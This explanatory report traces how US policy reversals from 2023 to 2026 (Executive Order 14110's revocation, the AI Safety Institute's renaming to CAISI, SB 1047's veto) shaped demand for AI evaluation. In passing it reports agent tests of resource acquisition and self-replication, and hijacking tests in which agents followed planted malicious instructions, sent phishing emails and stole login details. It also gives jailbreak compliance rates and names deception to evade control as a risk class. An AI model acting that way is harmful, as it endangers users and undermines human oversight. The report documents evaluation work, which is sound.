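# Political reversals in AI policy and the demand for AI evaluation research

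## What demand for AI evaluation did governments create in 2023 and 2024?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, or whether its safeguards hold. Many of the people and organizations that run these tests work for the companies that build the models, while third-party evaluators are independent of the developer. An audit is an outside check of whether a developer complies with a law or its own stated safety policy, and it may include evaluations.

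In 2023 and 2024 governments in the United States and Europe began to ask for evaluations of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. This created regulatory demand, meaning demand that exists because a law, a government body or an expected rule calls for the tests. Researchers built programs to meet it. From late 2024 governments withdrew, blocked, postponed or redirected much of what they had asked for, and in 2026 some of the demand returned in other forms. How much these reversals hurt evaluators depends on what the original demand consisted of and how firmly it was fixed in law.

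### A government test of an unreleased model

In late 2024, government teams from the US AI Safety Institute and the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) evaluated OpenAI's language model o1 before its public release, a practice called pre-deployment testing. The US institute was a small body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes the teams' work.

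The US institute and UK AISI tested, among other things, how much o1 could help someone attack a computer system. Evaluators place the model in a virtual environment with a task and some software tools, and let it act step by step until it succeeds or reaches a step limit. The US institute used 40 publicly available cybersecurity challenges. o1 solved 18 (45%), while the best of four comparison models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved 14 (35%). o1 solved every challenge that any of the other four solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them solved. UK AISI used its own set of 47 challenges, 32 of them private, so their solutions were less likely to be in a model's training data. On the tasks UK AISI rated at "cybersecurity apprentice" level, o1 solved 36% and the best comparison model solved 46%.

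One team therefore found o1 ahead and the other found it behind. The institutes concluded that it performed about as well as the comparison models, except in cryptography, and warned that smaller differences might lie within the margin of error. A gap of four challenges out of 40 is small. The version they received also made mistakes when it called tools and formatted its output. The teams worked around this with adjusted prompts and simple error recovery, and they noted that a version better optimized for tool use might have scored higher. Such results show what evaluators got a model to do in a limited time, which can be less than it is able to do.

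OpenAI received the findings before it released o1 on December 5, 2024. Officials also learned of them because specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had helped the US institute with the cyber tests. The public got a summary on December 18. Neither institute had the power to delay the release, and OpenAI had no legal obligation to hand over the model.

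The o1 exercise measured capabilities, meaning what a model can do. Convergence Analysis, a research group that reviewed AI regulation in 2024, distinguishes this from alignment, meaning what a model would do. Its review also describes early work by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, on whether AI agents could acquire resources and copy themselves. METR gave four agents 12 tasks. All four found a password stored in a file system, but none tricked a university student into giving up login details, and one researched a different person with the same name. METR concluded that the agents were far from being able to replicate on their own, but acknowledged that its tests were not robust and that better-equipped agents might do much better.

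In its review, Convergence Analysis judged METR to be arguably the only reputable third party then auditing frontier models for safety, as distinct from alignment. That is a strong claim, since the same review mentions projects at RAND and UK AISI, but it suggests how few outside organizations did this work. The review argued that companies did nearly all the meaningful research in-house and that outsiders had little financial reason to enter the field.

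### Four ways to create demand, and how to undo them

Governments can legally require developers to run tests or hand over the results, and how long a requirement lasts depends on who imposed it. If a legislature passed it, only another act of the legislature or a court can remove it. An executive order, which is a US president's written instruction to federal agencies, lasts until a president signs another one revoking it. A completed agency regulation takes longer to remove than an executive order, because the agency must normally propose the change and take public comments first. A proposed regulation never takes effect if nobody finishes it.

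The government can instead act as tester or buyer. It can employ its own evaluators, as in the o1 case, hire outside ones, or look at test results before it purchases a system. This does not require a legal duty on developers, but it does require staff, money and access to models. In the United States, Congress appropriates the money by fiscal year, so funding has to be decided again each year. A cabinet secretary can rename a testing body or give it new priorities without asking Congress. Where access to models depends on a voluntary agreement with no legal force, the developer can also stop cooperating.

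Official guidance, of which NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is the best-known American example, describes how to test AI systems without requiring anyone to do so. A new government can stop updating guidance or take it down, but it cannot easily stop companies from using methods they have already adopted, so in this respect guidance lasts better than many binding instruments. Guidance can also become mandatory. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI, issued in October 2023, instructed the Department of Homeland Security to incorporate the NIST framework into safety guidelines for operators of critical infrastructure, and it told White House officials to coordinate steps toward making all or part of those guidelines mandatory.

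Finally, the expectation of future laws created demand. Companies prepare for rules they think likely, and researchers and funders build the tests those rules will need. In 2024 there were good reasons to expect rules. Convergence Analysis cited a 2023 survey in which 98% of the experts who responded agreed that leading AI developers should carry out pre-deployment risk assessments, tests for dangerous capabilities and third-party audits. Convergence Analysis also argued that legislators could not require reliable safety tests because none yet existed, so someone had to develop them first, and that lawmakers would then demand third-party tests. On that view, the people who develop the tests bear the risk that the law never passes.

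The expectation of regulation is the easiest of these sources of demand to remove, because an election result or a governor's veto can end it without a repeal. It is also the hardest to measure. Reuters reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024) that the two companies agreed to give the US institute access to their models in August 2024, when California's legislators were about to vote on a broad AI bill. The timing fits the idea that companies cooperate voluntarily when they expect a mandatory rule, but it does not establish it, because both companies had already made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration.

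### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on October 30, 2023. It gave companies a reporting duty and agencies a long list of tasks.

The duty applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models with at least tens of billions of parameters that work across many contexts and perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples: making it substantially easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks through automated discovery of vulnerabilities; and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to block those uses.

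Nobody can tell whether a model meets such a definition before testing it, so the order set a provisional numerical threshold. Until the Secretary of Commerce set other conditions, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of computing clusters theoretically capable of more than 10^20 operations per second also had to report. A cluster running continuously at that maximum speed would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days.

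Companies above the threshold had to tell the government their training plans, who held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs), how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people act as adversaries to find flaws. NIST was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report any red-team tests they had run on four subjects: help with biological weapons, discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, use of software to influence real or virtual events, and the possibility of the model replicating itself.

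As worded, the order required companies to disclose tests, and a company that had run none would have had little to disclose. The order also did not set a passing score. It therefore made evaluation results valuable to officials without directly requiring anyone to hire an evaluator.

The legal power came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president collect information from companies to assess whether American industry can support national defense. Commerce first used it to send a mandatory survey, on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Gina Raimondo, the Secretary of Commerce, said that companies would have to share the safety data "so we can review it". According to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*, she did not say what the government might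 do after the review.

In September 2024 Commerce proposed a regulation to make the one-time survey routine (Federal Register, 2024). Each quarter, companies would report any training run above 10^26 operations that was in progress or planned within six months, and they would then have 30 days to answer the department's questions. Commerce justified the proposal on defense grounds. The military would want to build these models into its equipment, so it needed to know whether they were reliable and secure, and it needed warning of what hostile states or terrorists might do with them. The law required the department to treat the answers as confidential, so outside evaluators ordinarily could not have learned from them.

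In the same proposal, Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that responding would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. The estimate covers the paperwork and not the testing behind it, but the duty directly created little work for evaluators.

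Commerce also stated that the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", and later evidence supports this. The research organization Epoch AI estimates the training compute of notable models. Its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the first to pass 10^26 operations. Grok-3 came out in February 2025, a few weeks after President Trump revoked the order on January 20, so no model known to have crossed the threshold was released to the public while the duty was in force. An earlier case is possible, because Epoch AI relies on public information and some developers do not disclose their training compute. Companies also train models some time before releasing them, so xAI may have been planning or running Grok-3's training while the order still applied, and the duty covered plans.

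Models would soon have crossed the threshold. Extrapolating from current trends, Epoch AI projected around 30 notable models above it by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. In September 2025, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) described several recent models as probably past it. Trump revoked Biden's order just as the generation of models it was written for arrived.

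The tasks for agencies created more immediate work. NIST had 270 days, until late July 2024, to produce:

- a companion to its Risk Management Framework for generative AI, and another for secure software development;
- guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities, with a focus on those that could cause harm, such as in cybersecurity and biosecurity;
- guidelines that would enable developers to run red-team tests;
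- testing environments, together with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation.

The Department of Energy had the same period to plan its own evaluation tools for nuclear, biological, chemical and energy-security threats, and the order required it to consult third-party evaluators where appropriate. Homeland Security also had to consult outside model evaluators for its study of whether AI could help people make weapons of mass destruction. These clauses offered groups like METR contact with government and a reason to expect contracts, although the order itself provided no money for them.

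### The US institute at the end of 2024

The US AI Safety Institute was the most visible product of this period. The Biden administration set it up within NIST following the order, to develop tests and guidelines for advanced AI. The institute was small, with a budget of about $10 million. Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025) counted about 30 employees in Washington and San Francisco, some of them recruited from Stanford and MIT. NIST had also gathered a consortium of companies, universities and civil society groups around the institute to help with standards and test methods.

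The U.S. AI Safety Institute gained access to models through two agreements in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as memorandums of understanding under which the institute would receive major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after their public release. The institute planned to work closely with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to the companies. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, noted that the memorandums were not legally binding. They still led to joint pre-deployment evaluations of o1 and a model from Anthropic, which the two institutes had reported by the end of the year.

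In October 2024 Biden's National Security Memorandum, which AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) reproduces, made the institute the main point of contact for developers who wanted the government to test their frontier models. The institute was to lead unclassified testing for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and the autonomy of AI systems. The Department of Energy kept nuclear risks, and other agencies were to handle classified tests. Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) explains that the institute also had to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release, "subject to private sector cooperation". According to The Decoder, it had to report every year on its safety assessments. All these obligations fell on agencies, so a developer could still refuse testing.

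The institute's thirty people could not cover so many fields alone. The o1 tests had drawn on experts from the NSA and CISA for cyber and from the National Institutes of Health and Homeland Security for biology. On November 20 the institute formalized this kind of help in a task force, which it chaired and whose members included the Department of Defense and ten of the Department of Energy's national laboratories. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes it as a way to pool expertise and infrastructure and to run joint risk assessments. The task force probably helped the institute survive, because it gave defense and security agencies a stake in the testing.

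The institute's mandate and its agreements rested on executive decisions and voluntary promises. The Republican Party's 2024 platform promised to repeal the order, as MeriTalk noted when Trump did so. Any evaluator whose plans in the summer of 2024 relied on the order was therefore also relying on the result of the election.

### California and the European Union

California's SB 1047 could have created lasting demand for AI evaluation. The bill, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers of the largest and most expensive models to assess whether those models could cause catastrophic harm and, from 2026, to hire outside auditors every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

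The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. It presumes that a model does so if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The duty to evaluate was not due to apply until August 2025, so at the end of 2024 it was still only expected, though already written into law.

| Instrument | What it asked | Of whom | Legal force | Status at the end of 2024 |
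|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, reporting duty | Information on training, model weights and red-team results | Developers above 10^26 operations; owners of very large clusters | Binding, through the Defense Production Act, but revocable by any president | In force; one survey sent in January 2024 |
| Commerce's proposed regulation | Notifications every quarter, with answers to follow-up questions | The same companies | None until final | Comment period over; not final |
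| Executive Order 14110, tasks for NIST | Guidelines, benchmarks and testing environments | NIST, with other agencies | Binding on agencies; guidance voluntary for companies | In force; guidance on misuse risks in draft |
| Agreements of August 2024 | Access to major new models before and after release | Anthropic and OpenAI | None | In use; joint tests of two models reported |
| National Security Memorandum | Voluntary testing of at least two frontier models; yearly reports | The US institute | Binding on agencies; voluntary for developers | In force |
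| California's SB 1047 | Assessment for catastrophic harm; yearly outside audits | Developers of the largest models | Would have been a state statute | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| EU AI Act | Evaluation of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers that offer such models in the EU | Statute | In force; these duties due from August 2025 |

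## What changed when the 2023 order was revoked and the US AI Safety Institute renamed?

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, along with many other Biden-era orders. The revocation ended the order's instructions, but agencies had already spent almost fifteen months carrying them out. They had published guidance, surveyed developers, proposed a regulation and written rules for their own use of AI. Three days later, Trump addressed that work in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025).

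### What the revocation reached

Section 5 of the new order required three White House officials, responsible for science and technology, for AI and cryptocurrency, and for national security, to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under Biden's order. They had to identify any that conflicted, or might conflict, with the new policy of sustaining and enhancing American "global AI dominance". Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so. If they could not do this immediately, they had to grant all available exemptions in the meantime.

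This standard was loose enough that an official could treat a red-teaming guideline as an obstacle to dominance, because it takes developers time, or as a help, because customers trust tested products. The order did not list documents to withdraw, and it did not mention evaluation or the US institute. It gave the Office of Management and Budget 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and gave White House officials 180 days to write an action plan, which they released on July 23, 2025. Until then, evaluators who had planned around Biden's order had little official indication of what the government wanted in its place.

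Developers' duty to report large training runs ended at once. A later president could order the same reports under the Defense Production Act, the statute behind that duty, as long as Congress keeps the act in force. Commerce had proposed a quarterly reporting regulation in September 2024 but never made it final, so it did not need to be repealed. The agencies' unfinished tasks also lapsed, and the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security no longer had a presidential instruction to consult outside evaluators. Biden's order had provided no money for those consultations, so groups like METR mainly lost the prospect of work.

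NIST had already finished much of its work under the 2023 order. Its deadlines had fallen in July 2024, and it had published its companion on generative AI, AI 600-1, before the election. The president could still have NIST's documents rewritten, though he could not recall them from companies that had already adopted them. The action plan recommended that NIST revise its AI Risk Management Framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to the House Science Committee's hearing briefing, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). The framework itself was more secure than anything that depended on Biden's order, because the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 required NIST to write it.

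In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, attacking several AI systems, including Meta's language model Llama, with NIST's AI 600-1 as their guide. They found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards and reportedly found some of the document's categories too vague to use, but the finished study was never published. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* cites people familiar with the matter who told Wired that officials withheld the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been very difficult under Biden as well, so the change of government may explain only part of the decision. If the account is right, the expected reversal affected evaluation research before Trump revoked the order.

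### The institute in early 2025

Revoking Biden's 2023 order did not abolish the US AI Safety Institute, because the order had not created it. The Biden administration set up the institute inside NIST and announced it at the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*). Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* describes the institute as established under the order, but the order never mentioned it. The August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not depend on the order either, since they were between the institute and the companies.

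Staff cuts were a more immediate threat. On February 19, 2025, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to dismiss up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, or about 15%. The cuts targeted employees still on probation, which typically lasts a year at US agencies. Most of the institute's staff were on probation because it was so new, and Meyer wrote that it seemed "effectively done for". It had also lost its director, Elizabeth Kelly, who had announced her departure two weeks earlier, and NIST had no permanent director. But Howard Lutnick, confirmed as Commerce Secretary the day before the reports, had praised NIST's AI scientists at his hearing and said he wanted the world to follow American standards.

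The closure that Meyer feared did not happen. The institute was still operating in June, and later accounts describe departures but no mass dismissal. It also kept some prominent researchers. Paul Christiano, who had earlier led model alignment work at OpenAI, was still its head of AI safety in July 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The threat of closure may still have done damage, since researchers with better-paid offers elsewhere had good reason to take them that February.

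In March 2025 NIST gave members of the institute's consortium a new research agreement that left out the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness". Partners could still study these subjects, but NIST no longer formally asked them to. The change fits the opening section of Executive Order 14179, which calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". For a university group working on discrimination by AI models, the new wording probably mattered more than the revocation of the 2023 order, because the agreement governed its work with NIST.

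### Lutnick's new list of tasks

On June 3, 2025, Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed in the name of national security and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The institute had never had the power to limit innovators, so the statement's list of tasks is a better guide to what changed.

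| Subject | US AI Safety Institute, end of 2024 | CAISI, June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with developers | Main government contact for developers seeking tests | Industry's main government contact for testing and joint research | Kept |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators | Kept and widened |
| Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons | Led unclassified tests | Leads unclassified tests, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" | Kept |
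| Autonomy of AI systems | Among the risks to test | Not on the list | Dropped |
| Guidelines | Tests and guidelines for safe and secure AI | Guidelines and voluntary standards for security | Kept and narrowed |
| Other agencies | Chaired a testing task force | Develops and runs evaluations with defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence bodies | Kept |
| Foreign AI | Not a stated task | Compares US and adversary systems; tracks the adoption of foreign AI | Added |
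| Hidden flaws in adversaries' AI | Not a stated task | Looks for backdoors and covert malicious behavior | Added |
| Work abroad | Joint tests with UK AISI; a network of similar institutes | Resists "burdensome" foreign regulation; promotes US dominance of standards | Redirected |
| Minimum output | Seek tests of at least two frontier models; report yearly | Not on the list | Dropped |

CAISI kept the tasks the institute's testers had worked on in the o1 exercise. The three named risks were the same, developers still took part voluntarily, and the center stayed inside NIST. For AI safety researchers, the most important omission from Lutnick's list of risks was autonomy, meaning how far a model can act on its own and beyond human control. Lutnick introduced the list with "such as", so it did not rule out autonomy. Seven weeks later, the action plan brought it back by advising CAISI, the National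 Science Foundation and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA to prioritize work on keeping AI systems under human control, understanding how they work internally, and making them withstand attacks.

The plan went further than Lutnick's list in other ways. According to the House Science Committee's summary, it recommended that CAISI lead the evaluation of frontier models for threats involving chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It also called on NIST, CAISI, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy to build a national "ecosystem" for AI evaluations. Six months after revoking Biden's order, the administration was thus recommending more evaluation in several areas that the order had covered. Its reasons had changed, and the plan presented testing as a way to compete with other countries and protect national security. The plan did not require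 developers to submit to tests, so CAISI gained a broader mandate but no new power over the companies.

The second renaming changed much less. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* reports that in September 2026, after a lunch with AI executives at the White House, Trump signed a directive telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The center's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, opens with Lutnick's 2025 wording, using "SI" instead of "AI". Scientists normally use "superintelligence" for a system that surpasses people at every mental task, and the center has no such system to test. The new name is therefore confusing, but it does not change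 the staff's work.

### Testing under the new name

In the autumn of 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

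CAISI also tested the models' security. In one test, it gave AI agents a task for a simulated user and planted malicious instructions to divert them. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents built on the American frontier models. Some sent phishing emails or stole login details inside the simulation. In another test, CAISI made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique, a way of phrasing prompts to get around a model's safeguards. The same DeepSeek model answered 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

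Lutnick presented these results as proof that "American AI dominates", a political use of the findings that does not make the measurements wrong. Their main weakness is that outsiders cannot repeat all of them, because CAISI built some benchmarks privately with universities and other agencies. The center also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American ones. CAISI therefore still tested for political slant after "AI fairness" was removed from the consortium's agreement, this time looking for a foreign government's propaganda.

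CAISI also continued to work with outside bodies. By June 2026 NIST had listed a research agreement between CAISI and OpenMined, a nonprofit, and a memorandum with the General Services Administration, the agency that manages much federal purchasing. Under the memorandum, CAISI would support evaluations when the government buys AI systems. The OpenMined agreement is a small example of the formal research role that the old institute's supporters had wanted for organizations that do not develop frontier models.

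In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, they cover evaluations before release and targeted research. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that NIST had also renegotiated the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to match Lutnick's directives and the action plan. CAISI now had agreements with five developers, up from two in 2024. One of them, xAI, had stayed out of the Biden-era effort to develop standards with the institute. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations.

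The task force that the AI Safety Institute set up in November 2024 also grew under CAISI, to more than 10 agencies by May 2026, according to NIST. Defense and security agencies' interest in CAISI's tests fitted the new administration's priorities.

The figure of 40 evaluations is hard to interpret because one evaluation could be a week with a single benchmark or months of work by several agencies. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that CAISI published assessments of Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro but revealed little about how it tests language models. CAISI's findings on American models are even harder to establish. Transformer compared the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published alongside their 2026 models GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable. The documents list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found less,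 or its findings may have stayed confidential. The second explanation is plausible because the new agreements put testing in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). A year earlier, Lutnick's list had put CAISI in charge of unclassified evaluations.

### Money and directors

Congress gave the center $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. This unchanged budget is one of the clearest signs of continuity after the reversal, but it bought less each year while the center's list of tasks and the number of participating developers grew. If CAISI still had about 30 employees, as the institute did in January 2025, $10 million came to roughly $330,000 a person for salaries, computing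 and everything else.

The center supplemented this with a $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years. Transformer put the center's total funding for 2026 at about $15 million, roughly a sixth of what UK AISI had. A loan is a weak basis for hiring because, when it ends, the appropriation must cover the staff it paid for. Michael Kratsios, the president's top science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources". He explained that testing experts could easily earn more at private companies. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored a bill to establish the center in law, thought it would eventually need close to $100 million a year.

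The center's leadership was far less stable than its budget. In April 2026 it chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director, and the White House removed him four days later. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites the Washington Post's explanation that officials acted after realizing he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. A rule against former employees of a disfavored company would shrink an already small pool of recruits, because much of the expertise in testing frontier models is inside the companies that build them. The White House did not exclude everyone from industry, since Christiano, who came from OpenAI, kept his post.

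Chris Fall, a physical-sciences administrator who had held senior posts at the Department of Energy, took over the same month and resigned in July. A department official said the appointment had been temporary from the start (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head while he looked for a permanent one, and he still held both jobs in November. A body of a few dozen specialists can keep running tests without a permanent director, but it has more difficulty defending its budget, or insisting that officials read its results, when its head also runs all of NIST.

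### The halt to public reports

In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross among them. People familiar with the matter said the halt would last while agencies carried out an executive order on AI model testing that Trump had signed the week before. They said CAISI was still evaluating models internally and working with other agencies.

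The White House had already told CAISI to take down the announcement of its May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The reporting does not suggest that it canceled the agreements themselves. Some officials took the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over evaluation, and thought that the new order gave another group work CAISI was already doing. OpenAI, which had discussed CAISI's importance with officials, publicly called in the same month for the center to have more resources and responsibilities. A developer had reason to want a stronger CAISI, since it was a civilian body that companies already knew, and national security officials might be more willing to delay a release.

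The halt was incomplete, as CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on July 17. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters and run it. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates it as probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier. CAISI found that its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American reference models, but that it seemed more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaking than other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested.

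In 2025 Lutnick said that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind". Nine months later his own department published a finding that a Chinese company was only months behind on a security-relevant skill. This is reassuring evidence about the quality of CAISI's work, since the testers evidently did not shape their results to fit the secretary's message. CAISI also acknowledged that its measurements have limits, because users who run an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards however well those safeguards perform in a test.

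The assessment also complicates the security argument for the halt. A public report on how well a model can attack computer systems might help criminals choose a model, which is a reasonable ground for withholding some results. But that concern applies at least as strongly to GLM-5.2, which anyone can run without the developer's supervision, as to an American model behind a company's own controls. Officials may have had other reasons to treat the two differently. The action plan directed CAISI to publish on Chinese models, while a report on an American model could embarrass its developer or reveal a weakness before the company has fixed it.

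By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. In November the center was still not publishing its research, according to the Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. NIST did issue guidance under the CAISSI name on preparing for and responding to incidents during AI training and evaluation. Such guidance can help developers run safer tests, but it does not show outsiders how a particular model performed. The o1 summary in 2024 showed that two government teams had reached different rankings and that both warned about the margin of error. Details like these help outside evaluators compare methods, notice tasks that have become too easy, and avoid repeating work.

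### Influence and independence

The center's tests seem to have had little effect on the government's largest decision about AI models in 2026. In June the administration restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on national security grounds and lifted the ban nearly three weeks later. CAISI appears to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its technical capabilities. Yet Transformer attributes the outcome to a contest among senior officials, business leaders and the president's advisers. Neither government officials nor the companies had a legal duty to consider CAISI's findings.

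CAISI was also missing from new arrangements that would once have been an obvious fit for it. Biden's National Security Memorandum had put the institute at the center of government testing, but the memorandum that the White House published in June 2026 named security officials, and not CAISI, in its section on AI threats. In July the White House started Gold Eagle, a program to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities found with the help of AI. The named participants included the Commerce Department but not CAISI.

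On October 12, 2026, The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. According to a senior Commerce official cited in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which carries Reuters' summary, Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the center six months earlier. If that is correct, Cairncross already had a part in running CAISI when he told it to stop publishing. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move.

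The Associated Press reported on November 8 that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. The AP cited two former government officials who spoke anonymously, so the details remain uncertain, though the account is consistent with the plan reported in October. An informal arrangement leaves the official chain of command through NIST in place and gives outsiders no document showing who can change or suppress a finding.

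There is considerable evidence of continuity. Two people familiar with the center told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models and doing research as it had since the Biden administration. Its appropriation and the main risks it tested for were unchanged, and more developers and agencies took part than in 2024. Some observers also told the Associated Press that proximity to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible, since if officials ignored CAISI's results on Mythos partly because its staff were not in the discussions, including them might correct that. The promised money had not arrived by November, when the center's budget was still $10 million a year.

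Critics accept that testing continues but doubt its results will remain independent. They told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, argued that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter to be decided in secret, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked what role government testers still have when the largest companies are encouraged to build their own evaluation teams or hire outside firms. No public evidence shows that officials have changed a CAISI result, but critics worry that without published reports, nobody outside would know if they had.

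Much of the disagreement is about what government testing is for. Officials deciding whether a model threatens national security need competent testers with access to it, which the center still provides. But researchers, customers and legislators need results they can check, so for them the halt to publication was a larger loss than either change of name. Until June 2026, skeptics could read CAISI's reports and judge the work for themselves, but the claim that testing has continued as before now relies largely on anonymous sources.

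## What did the veto of California's SB 1047 take away, and what replaced it?

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, almost four months before Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The bill would have been the first US law to make frontier developers pay for a yearly outside audit. It never took effect, so evaluators could only anticipate it. The US AI Safety Institute, by contrast, continued under another name after the change of president.

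### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, calculated at average cloud-computing prices. Biden's order used the same number of operations but had no cost condition. The bill would also have covered companies that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on additional data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spending more than $10 million. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have updated both operations thresholds every year, while the dollar amounts would have risen only with inflation.

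SB 1047 would have required developers to guard against "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on the same scale caused by a model acting with limited human oversight, if its actions would be crimes when committed by a person.

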